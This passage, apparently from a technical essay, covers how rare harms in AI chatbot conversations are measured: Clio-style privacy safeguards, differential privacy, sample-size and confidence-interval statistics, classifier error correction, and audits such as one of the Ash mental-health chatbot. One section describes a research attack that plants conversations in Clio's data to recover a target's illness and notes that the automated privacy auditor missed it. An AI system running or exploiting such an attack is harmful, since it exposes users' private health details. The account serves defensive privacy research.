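Anthropic merges some clusters below the minimum size with others instead of dropping them, so their cases may remain under a broader label that doesn't mention them.

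A classifier with fixed answers avoids the losses from clustering, because every "yes" goes into the same total. Anthropic still suppresses any category below its minimum number of users, but readers can sometimes recover the suppressed count by subtraction. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium frustration, the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

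Deleting data quickly also limits the size of a sample. Suppose a service deletes conversations after 30 days and has 300,000 users in that time. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 produces 30 cases a month, which is below the minimum of 100. After a year the fault has produced 360 cases, but none has appeared in a monthly report. The service could solve this by keeping a running total after it deletes the text, but only for faults it had already defined.

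A larger sample doesn't correct for excluding whole groups of users. Anthropic's published Clio results exclude business customers, and the METR study used data only from consumers who had opted to let Anthropic use it to improve its models.

Filtering can leave only a small fraction of even a very large sample. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations. It excluded those in which Claude was writing stories or other content, and kept the ones that a classifier identified as personal exchanges driven by emotional or psychological needs. Roleplay counted only if the user had sent at least four messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total.

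Romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of all conversations, or fewer than about 4,500. Anthropic judged this too little for rigorous analysis and left roleplay out of the rest of the study. For coaching, counselling and companionship, it reported that Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of conversations, and that users' messages usually became slightly more positive. The study therefore put an upper limit on how common roleplay was, but could not describe what happened in those conversations. That limit depends on the four-message rule and on Claude's training, which discourages such roleplay, so it is a poor guide to products built for companionship.

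### Differential privacy

Clio's safeguards depend on language models following instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Imagine running an analysis twice, once with your conversation in the data and once without it. The analysis is differentially private if its published results would be almost equally likely in both cases, so that a reader can learn very little about whether your conversation was there. Formally, for any possible set of results,

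probability with your conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ,

and the same must hold with the two cases swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, including your conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, leaving δ aside. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

Software does this by adding random noise. For a simple count with ε = 0.1, the noise typically moves the published number by about 14. A true count of 10,000 might come out as 9,986 or 10,014, which makes no practical difference. But a true count of 10 might come out as 24 or −4.

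*Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a differentially private system modelled on Clio and built at Google Research. The system adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from an approved list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the final description. Because that model receives no conversations or summaries of them, it can't repeat private details from them.

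The team tested Urania on public chats and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio were also found by Urania, as a share of the copy's topics. In the table, ε is the sum of the ε values for the cluster centres, cluster sizes, keyword counts and approved list. The next column gives e^ε.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Factor allowed | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
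| None | no limit | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 150 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to about 300 at the high one. The settings that preserved most topics gave an almost meaningless formal guarantee, since a factor of 24 million rules out very little. Moving from the very low setting to the low one eliminated only 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. It seems most likely to exclude unusual ones.

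A language model asked to compare summaries preferred Urania's to the non-private ones 62% to 70% of the time, but when it scored them separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Differential privacy makes rare patterns harder to discover, but it can have little effect on counts of a fault the analyst has already defined. Urania's noise on cluster sizes, with ε = 1, typically changes a count by one or two. If a classifier finds 100 cases in a million conversations, sampling variation already moves that count by about ten, so the extra noise hardly matters.

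That holds only if each person contributes one item to the count. Urania protects individual conversations, but most users have many, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To protect a user who might contribute 50 conversations, the noise would have to be 50 times as large, or about 70 on a count of 100. Counting affected users instead of conversations avoids the problem, because each user then adds at most one to the count.

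Google has used Urania to analyse text prompts, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026). According to *SHIP* (2026), which uses Urania as a baseline, most earlier private methods release counts for only one attribute at a time. A researcher could learn from these counts how many conversations contain flattery and how many concern health, but not whether flattery is more common in conversations about health. Researchers are now trying to remove this restriction.

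### The privacy objection

Critics of systems like Clio argue that combining several imperfect safeguards doesn't produce a dependable one. Annamalai and colleagues tested this on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with WildChat data. They assumed an attacker who could plant conversations in the data and who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, the attacker identified the target's illness in 39 of 100 cases, compared with 22 for an educated guess from the known facts. When the attacker answered only if confident, it gave 17 answers, all correct.

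The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a version built on Qwen, a different model family, for which Anthropic had not designed the prompts. Attacks also succeeded less often as the data grew. In a sample of 100,000 conversations processed by Claude models, the confident attack worked on 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The attacker's answers about those people were still always correct.

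In one set of trials, the automated privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had extracted an illness, and it gave more than half of them the top privacy score. Its stated reasons were often that the descriptions contained no names or locations and that the symptoms were generic, but a few ordinary details can identify someone in combination. Urania resisted the attack better. With Claude models and ε = 25, the share of the attacker's confident answers that were correct fell from 100% to 48%, although that value of ε is too high to offer much of a formal privacy guarantee.

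Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but considers the attack impractical. An attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when a study was taking place or what it was about. Enough of those conversations would also have to end up in the sample by chance, Clio would have to group them, and checks of the results by both software and staff would have to miss them. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's published clusters. They identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

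Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit doesn't rule out their attack. Opening the system to outside researchers gives those researchers, or people they know, inside knowledge and a motive to plant conversations. The two sides are partly addressing different risks. The audit is fairly good evidence that an ordinary reader of the published clusters can't identify anyone, while the attack shows that Clio can't guarantee privacy against someone who tampers with the data.

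Some objections would remain even if no data leaked. Tamkin and colleagues accept that users may find such analysis invasive, that a description of a community can expose its members without naming anyone, and that others could misuse similar tools against civil liberties. They reply that conversations reveal harms that testing before release can't catch, and that the public benefits from knowing how people use AI. They also point to limits on staff access and to their decision to publish the method.

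The promise that staff don't read conversations applies only to research and product analysis. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that a separate safety version can link results to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised staff can see those results. That version has no minimum cluster size, so it could in principle reveal much rarer faults. But linking conversations to accounts is easier to justify for stopping organised abuse than for counting minor errors such as wrong opening hours.

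After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. This should make the published data safer, but it will also hide more clusters. In the earlier example, raising the minimum from 100 users to 500 would increase the sample needed from one million users to five million.

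## How low a rate a sample can detect

Even when no privacy rule hides small counts, a sample may be too small to contain a rare harm. To isolate this problem, suppose the classifier is perfect, flagging every harmful conversation and no harmless ones. Real classifiers make errors, which matter a great deal when harm is rare, but even a perfect classifier's results would depend on which conversations happened to be sampled.

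### The chance of finding nothing

Suppose a share p of all conversations contains the harm. The chance that a randomly chosen conversation is harmless is then 1 − p. If an analyst draws n conversations independently of one another, the chance that all of them are harmless is

chance of finding no case = (1 − p)^n.

If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 conversations will contain one case on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the analyst needs to sample about 30,000 conversations.

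The same equation shows what an analyst can conclude from an empty sample. If a certain rate would have produced an empty sample less than 5% of the time, that rate is implausible. The highest rate that remains plausible solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so

np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n.

If a sample of n conversations contains no case, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 conversations, the bound is about 0.1%. Lowering it to 0.003%, roughly the detection threshold that OpenAI preregistered for one of its studies, would take 100,000 conversations with no case. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on small clinical trials, recommends a formula that works for any confidence level.

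The bound is the highest plausible rate, which can be far above the real one. If a harm never occurs, a sample of 600 conversations still gives a bound of 0.5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this problem in drug regulation, where official guidance favours the rule of three for side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, which can make some of them look more common than they are.

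Finding no harms in a sample also means little if the search wasn't thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which covers medical trials, recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. For now we assume a perfect classifier, so the search is thorough and only the number of conversations matters.

In the earlier example of a service with 100 million daily conversations, finding no cases in a sample of 10,000 would still be consistent with up to about 30,000 cases a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that at such a scale, events that nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

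### Intervals for small counts

If the sample does contain a few cases, the analyst can report a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, should capture the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook version, also known as the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the share of harmful conversations in the sample. The trouble is that this formula uses the observed share to work out its own margin of error. If the sample contains no case, p̂ is zero and so is the margin, as though the sample had proved that the harm never occurs. If there is one case in 10,000, the interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

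The Wilson interval avoids this by including every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random variation between samples, is calculated separately for each rate, as if that rate were correct. A true rate of 3 in 10,000 would quite often produce very low counts, so the interval includes it even when the analyst finds nothing. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the effect is like adding about four imaginary observations, half of them positive, which pulls the middle of the interval towards 50%.

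The Clopper–Pearson method also tests every possible rate, but it uses exact probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. It excludes a rate if, at that rate, there would be less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low. The resulting interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than it needs to be.

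The table gives all three intervals for a sample of 10,000 conversations, in cases per 10,000.

| Cases found | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 5.4 to 18.4 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

When a sample of size n contains no cases, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n under the rule of three. The Clopper–Pearson limit is higher because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper side.

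If the true rate is one in 10,000, the textbook interval from a sample of this size includes it only 63% of the time, because the interval misses whenever the sample contains no harms. The Wilson interval includes it 92% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval 98%. Anglin found a similar failure in simulations of classifier accuracy, where the proportions are close to 100% instead of 0%. With fewer than 50 texts, the textbook interval often included the true value less than 90% of the time, and in some cases 60% or less. The Wilson interval did well, but the simulations only covered proportions up to 95%, which corresponds to a harm rate of 5%. For much rarer harms, the Clopper–Pearson interval is the safer choice.

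### Detecting a change

Developers often want to know whether an update made a harm less common. If the harm occurred in 0.10% of conversations before the update and 0.076% afterwards, a reduction of about a quarter, telling the two rates apart takes about 240,000 conversations from each period. Only 3,000 conversations are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one case at the higher rate.

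The sample must be this large because a count of rare cases varies at random by about its own square root. The developer would expect 240 cases in 240,000 conversations before the update and about 182 in the same number after it. The difference of 58 has a random variation of about √(240 + 182), or 21. With a tenth of the data, the developer would expect 24 cases before and 18 after, a difference of 6, which is less than its random variation of about 6.5.

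The usual formula is

conversations per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two periods. The 1.96 belongs to a 5% two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real change of the assumed size in 80% of attempts. For 0.10% and 0.076%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.00176 ÷ 0.00024², or about 240,000.

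| Rate after the update (0.10% before) | Reduction | Conversations per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50% | 47,000 |
| 0.076% | 24% | 240,000 |
| 0.09% | 10% | 1.5 million |

Smaller improvements require much larger samples because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Rarer harms also require larger samples. Detecting the same 24% reduction from a starting rate of one in 10,000 would take about 2.4 million conversations per period.

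A developer with too little data will usually find no significant change, whether or not the update worked. With 24,000 conversations per period, the test would miss the drop from 0.10% to 0.076% about 86% of the time. More data can't correct for a change in what people ask for, which may move the rate if, for example, the update arrives just as students return from their holidays.

### Many conversations from one user

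All of these calculations assume that conversations are independent, but someone who asks a chatbot to praise one poem will probably ask it to praise another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs to study whether users give up after a chatbot refuses a request. The largest group, with GPT-4 Turbo, had 36,410 conversations from 4,483 internet addresses, which the study used as a stand-in for users. About 93% of these conversations came from an address that appeared more than once.

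Repeat users reduce the amount of information in a sample. The design effect measures by how much:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here, m is the average number of sampled conversations per user, and ρ (rho) measures how alike one user's conversations are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than conversations from different users, and 1 if each user's conversations either all contain the harm or all lack it. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would be equally informative.

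Suppose the developer in the earlier example samples ten conversations from each user, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the developer needs about 348,000 conversations per period instead of 240,000. The design effect can be much larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers, about 20 to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt were fairly similar (ρ = 0.258), so the design effect was 5.9, and the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

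Kireyev's results show that grouping conversations by user, instead of treating them as independent, can widen a confidence interval much more in one sample than in another. For GPT-4 Turbo, the width rose from 2.4 percentage points to 12.6. For a set of GPT-4o conversations in which only 34% came from repeat addresses, it rose from 2.4 points to 2.9. These intervals are for the effect of a refusal on whether the user continues, so they don't give a value of ρ for any harm. An analyst would have to estimate ρ from the harm's own data, which is difficult with few cases.

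In an extreme case, grouping by user can make a large sample no better than a much smaller one. Suppose a harm affects one user in 10,000 but occurs in every conversation that user has. An analyst who reads 30,000 conversations, ten from each of 3,000 users, has a 74% chance of missing it, compared with 5% if the conversations were independent. If the analyst finds nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, instead of the 0.01% it would give if the conversations were independent.

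Replies within a conversation depend on one another too. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analysed 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations. For running totals, which carry over everything that came before, the pairs were equivalent to only about 435 independent pairs. For a measure of how far the meaning shifts from one turn to the next, they were equivalent to 10,394. A label such as "this reply contains flattery" probably falls in between. The conversations came from only five users, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

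Different users' conversations can also be linked, because people copy prompts from one another. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched a public collection of a million conversations for hostility towards chatbots in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* Their word patterns flagged 6,403 messages as attempts to override a model's rules, but these contained only 2,199 distinct texts. Grouping by user wouldn't catch texts repeated across users.

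One remedy is to sample a single conversation from each user. This counts a user with one conversation as much as a user with 100, so the analyst has to weight each user by their number of conversations to estimate the share of conversations that contain the harm. Another is to keep all the conversations and use a cluster bootstrap, in which software repeatedly draws whole users at random from the sample, with replacement, and records how much the rate varies. If the sample contains no cases, the basic version gives a confidence interval of zero width, because every redraw also contains no cases. Anglin's version prevents this by adding an imaginary user with one positive and one negative text.

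### Looking harder where harm is likely

Reading randomly chosen conversations is an inefficient way to find rare harms. An analyst can instead divide the traffic into groups, known as strata, and read more from the groups where harm seems likely. A cheap screener might pick out conversations in which the user writes "that's wrong" or "you didn't check". Harmful conversations will then be too common among those the analyst reads, so each group's rate has to count in proportion to the group's share of the traffic:

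prevalence = sum over all groups of (group's share of traffic × rate within the group).

Suppose the screener marks 1% of conversations as suspect, and the analyst reads 1,000 from each group.

| Group | Share of traffic | Conversations read | Harmful | Rate in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| All others | 99% | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The estimated prevalence is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0%, or 0.05%. Without the weights, the analyst would have reported 50 cases in 2,000, or 2.5%, which is 50 times as high. At the estimated prevalence, a simple random sample of 2,000 conversations would probably have contained only one case, so oversampling produced far more cases to study.

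The zero in the second row makes the estimate uncertain. By the rule of three, the rate among all other conversations, which make up 99% of the traffic, could be as high as 0.3%. The true prevalence could therefore be about seven times the estimate. If the rate were 0.1%, these other conversations would contain about two thirds of all the harm, and the analyst would still have had a 37% chance of finding none in the sample. The museum visitor who never complained would be among these other conversations. Reading more suspect conversations wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the others, of which the analyst has read only a tiny fraction.

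Zeng and colleagues' study shows both the use of reweighting and this blind spot. They took up to 80 flagged messages from each of eight categories and had a language model check whether the hostility was genuine. The hostility was genuine in 37.6% of the checked flags. Small categories had too much influence on this figure, and weighting each category by its number of flags raised it to 39.5%. The correction was small, but it could have been large, because the share of genuine cases ranged from 1.3% for identity-based hate to 82.4% for attempts to override the model's rules.

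They also checked 29 messages that neither their word patterns nor a separate moderation system had flagged, and found four missed cases, or 13.8% (95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%). If those 29 messages were typical of the unflagged ones, even the low end of that range would mean more missed cases than flagged messages, since the two systems together flagged only 4.96% of all messages. Their adjusted estimate of 0.90% for mistreatment aimed at the chatbot corrects for false flags but not for missed cases. Mistreatment of a chatbot is not a harm to users, but a study of flattery that sampled only suspicious-looking replies would also leave out the cases its filter missed.

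Akpinar and colleagues have the same problem. In their preferred method, a classifier that needs little compute chooses which replies a language model judges, which avoids about 97% of the judging. They acknowledge that without a representative sample of all replies, they can't estimate what share of the faults they catch or how common the faults are.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) combined a search of suspect conversations with a random sample. It examined conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. The aim was to measure how often a user showed signs of suicide or self-harm risk and received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. These risks are severe, but the design would also suit minor harms.

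The sample consisted of 10,000 random Ash conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model judged each conversation four times. Ash already has a safety classifier that displays a banner with crisis resources, so clinicians reviewed only the conversations that the model had flagged and the classifier had missed.

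In September, a conversation qualified for review if the judge flagged it in at least one of four runs. The judge flagged 576 conversations, and the classifier had already caught 300 of them. Clinicians read the other 276 and confirmed a risk in 45. Ash had offered crisis resources in 42 of these, which left three failures, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent. The September rule sent clinicians more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December the team required flags in three of the four runs. The judge flagged 224 conversations, the classifier had caught 156 of them, and clinicians confirmed a risk in 35 of the remaining 68. Ash had offered resources in all 35.

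The three failures are 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations, the rate the paper emphasises. They are also 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, and 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations sampled. The last figure is the closest to a prevalence, but it counts only failures that the judge flagged.

Running the judge four times gives limited protection against missed cases. Repeated verdicts from one model tend to agree, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same design-effect formula to them. If ρ were 0.7 (an invented value), four runs would give only as much information as about 1.3 independent verdicts. If the judge can't interpret a phrase, it will probably miss it in every run. For example, one Ash user referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours. Ash recognised the code, but the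 safety classifier wasn't triggered when the user relied on the code alone.

The team therefore also drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and gave them to clinicians who couldn't see the judge's or the classifier's decisions. The clinicians found signs of risk in six. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six, so the sample contained no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5% of all conversations. This is the lowest upper bound a sample of 600 can give, because any failure would have raised it.

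The next table shows how likely the sample was to contain no failures at various true rates.

| True share of conversations with a failure | Chance of no failures in 600 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 200 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% |
| 3 in 20,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94% |

Finding no failures in the sample of 600 conversations is strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, but it can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000. It also gives almost no evidence about whether the three known failures were the only ones. A sample of this size would very probably contain no failures if those three were the only ones, and that would still be more likely than not if there were 17 more. The team acknowledges that some failures may be too rare for the sample to detect, and doesn't extend its bound on the failure rate to users who declined to share their data.

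Only six of the 600 conversations involved risk, so only those six show how Ash responds to users in danger. With no failures in six, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among such users is about 39%, compared with 0.5% for conversations in general. (The rule of three would give 50% for the six, but it is inaccurate for very small samples.) The 80 confirmed cases from the wider search are more reassuring, since Ash offered resources in 77 of them, but they include only cases the judge recognised.

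Stamatis and colleagues also tried to estimate how many failures the judge had missed. The judge flagged all six risky conversations in the random sample, which is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. Dividing the three known failures by 0.54 gives about 5.5 failures in 20,000 conversations. This assumes that the judge detects failures as reliably as other risky conversations. However, Ash responded correctly in all six conversations, so they may have been easier to detect than those in which Ash failed.

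A much lower bound would require clinicians to read far more conversations. If they read all 20,000 and found only the same three failures, the upper bound would be about 0.04%.

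## False alarms and misses when harm is rare

When a harm is rare, even a classifier with a tiny false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier flags some of the harmful conversations and, by mistake, some of the harmless ones. If p is the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the share of all conversations that it flags is

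q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

The first term is the share of true flags, and the second is the share of false flags. Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains.

Suppose a developer runs a classifier on a million conversations, 0.05% of which contain harmful flattery. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, which would be very good for such a subtle judgement.

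| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 998,500 | 998,550 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The flagged rate is 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate. Only 450 of the 1,450 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is 31%. The classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, but there are 1,999 of them for every harmful one.

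The same classifier does much better on common harms.

| True prevalence | True flags per million | False flags per million | Flagged rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 950 | 4.6% | 98% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | 47% |
| 0.05% | 450 | 1,000 | 0.145% | 31% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 0.109% | 8% |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0% |

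As the harm becomes rarer, the flagged rate approaches the classifier's false-positive rate of 0.1%. A validation set can easily hide this problem. If half of its conversations were harmful, 99.9% of the classifier's flags would be correct.

In a footnote to its estimates of severe mental distress among ChatGPT users, OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In the post, OpenAI gives no error rates for its classifiers and doesn't say whether the estimates allow for errors. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania, 0.01% of messages, even if no message showed signs of either.

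### Correcting the flagged rate

A developer that knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for p:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. The numerator is the flagged rate minus the false-positive rate, and the denominator mainly corrects for missed cases. In the example, the numerator is 0.00145 − 0.001 = 0.00045 and the denominator is 0.899. Dividing them gives the true prevalence of 0.05%.

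A small error in the assumed specificity can change the result a lot, because the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. Suppose the specificity is really 99.95%, but the developer believes it is 99.9%. The classifier flags about 950 conversations, or 0.095%. The developer subtracts 0.1% and gets a corrected prevalence of −0.006%. If the specificity is really 99.85%, the same correction gives 0.106%, about twice the true rate.

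Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a negative result means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed rate. The developer at least learns from a negative result that something is wrong, whereas the estimate of 0.106% is just as wrong but looks plausible.

Errors in the sensitivity distort the estimate much less. If the classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and the developer believes it catches 90%, the corrected prevalence is 0.044% instead of 0.05%.

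The developer therefore needs a very precise estimate of specificity, which requires testing the classifier on many conversations that people have confirmed to be harmless. By the rule of three, showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 such conversations with no false flags. Even a rate of 0.01% would add 100 false flags per million conversations, compared with 450 true ones.

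The classifier in the example couldn't pass that test, since it would wrongly flag about 30 of the 30,000 verified harmless conversations. Because that count would vary randomly, the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.09%. Reducing the margin of error to about 0.01 percentage points would take roughly 380,000 verified harmless conversations.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the human labelling between positive and negative examples so that the confidence interval is as narrow as possible. When harm is this rare, nearly all the labelling should go to harmless conversations. In this example, the variance formula from Edwards and colleagues implies labelling about 210 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

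Published calibration sets are often far smaller. To illustrate the method, Edwards and colleagues used a survey of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom tested positive for HIV. The same arithmetic applies to less severe harms. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had correctly given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected women, a specificity of 96.9%. The correction reduced the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% if all 32 women had tested negative, and about −1% if only 30 had.

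Studies that use language models as raters face the same limit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected for errors in GPT-5.4's judgements of whether items from different peer reviews were similar. GPT-5.4 misjudged three of the 94 dissimilar pairs used to measure its specificity, so the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%. That much uncertainty may be tolerable when similar pairs are common, but it would make the correction useless for a harm that occurs in 0.05% of conversations.

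The correction also assumes that error rates are the same in the traffic as in the calibration set. That study assumed they were constant across 65,704 pairs. A developer who calibrates on obvious flattery and bland factual questions will probably overestimate sensitivity and specificity, because real conversations include many harder cases.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged conversations

The developer can avoid relying on borrowed error rates by having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations and another of the unflagged ones. The prevalence is then

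p = q × PPV + (1 − q) × FOR,

where PPV is the positive predictive value and FOR the false omission rate. In the example, this is 0.145% × 31% + 99.855% × 0.005%, or 0.045% + 0.005%.

Checking the flagged conversations takes little work. If people read 400 of them, they should find about 124 harmful ones, which would put the first term at 0.045%, with a margin of error of about 0.007 percentage points.

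Measuring harm among unflagged conversations requires a lot of reading because only about one in 20,000 is harmful. The table shows the upper bound on prevalence if readers find no harm in the unflagged conversations they read, assuming the first term is known exactly.

| Unflagged conversations read | Chance of finding no harm | Upper bound on prevalence if none found |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 98% | 0.79% |
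| 6,000 | 74% | 0.095% |
| 30,000 | 22% | 0.055% |

After reading 400 flagged and 400 unflagged conversations, the developer would know the number of true flags quite well but could rule out only a prevalence above 0.79%, sixteen times the true figure. Estimating the number of misses to within half its value would require reading about 300,000 unflagged conversations. The developer can't reuse the audit's results for another period, because the positive predictive value and the false omission rate both change with the prevalence.

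Reviewing only flagged conversations can miss every defect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore, using simulated customers. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated quality gate flagged none, but a human reader confirmed 23 distinct defects. With no flags, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can't be above zero, so no correction of the gate's output could have revealed the defects.

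The language model that rated a set of 220 conversations noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, with no category for a faulty basket or a mishandled confirmation. It scored 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". The gate responded only to crashes and failed automatic checks, so those scores had no effect on it. An ordinary estimate of the model's sensitivity would not have revealed this problem, because the fault was in how the software used the model's answers.

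Human readers miss cases too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read another 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and eight conversations were on both lists. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had overlooked a real defect. An audit based on the second reader alone would have put the defect rate at 11% instead of 19%.

Readers' false alarms can be even more damaging. In the flattery example, suppose the human readers wrongly report harm in one of every 1,000 harmless conversations. For every 20,000 unflagged conversations they read, they would report about 20 false cases and one real one. The estimated prevalence would be 0.15%, three times the true rate and almost the same as the uncorrected flagged rate. The developer can remove some of these errors by giving every reported case to a second reader, but that won't help if both readers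 apply the definition too broadly.

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) ran a two-sided audit on 2,977 incident logs from a British police force. They split the logs into 3,850 passages and used a small language model to check each one for signs of four problems. People then reviewed 250 passages, including many in which the model had found nothing. The review substantially reduced the estimated rates.

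| Sign in the incident log | Model's rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4% to 26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3% to 10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1% to 4.0% |

For homelessness, the model had flagged people who were only staying in a hotel or in hospital. The reviewers agreed with it on all 171 passages it had marked as showing no signs of homelessness. The interval comes from resampling the reviewed passages, which included no misses, so it makes no allowance for them. By the rule of three, up to about 1.8% of passages marked clear could still contain signs of homelessness, so the interval's upper limit of 4.0% is probably too low. The 1.8% is itself a rough bound, because the reviewers didn't choose the passages purely at random.

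### Why minor harms suffer most

Minor harms have fewer distinctive features for a classifier to detect than severe ones. Flattery may consist only of a warm adjective and a missing warning, and many harmless replies have these features too. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more real cases but also produces more false flags. The next table uses invented error rates to compare two harms, each with a prevalence of 0.05%.

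| | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags per million | False flags per million | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous harm | 95% | 99.99% | 475 | 100 | 83% |
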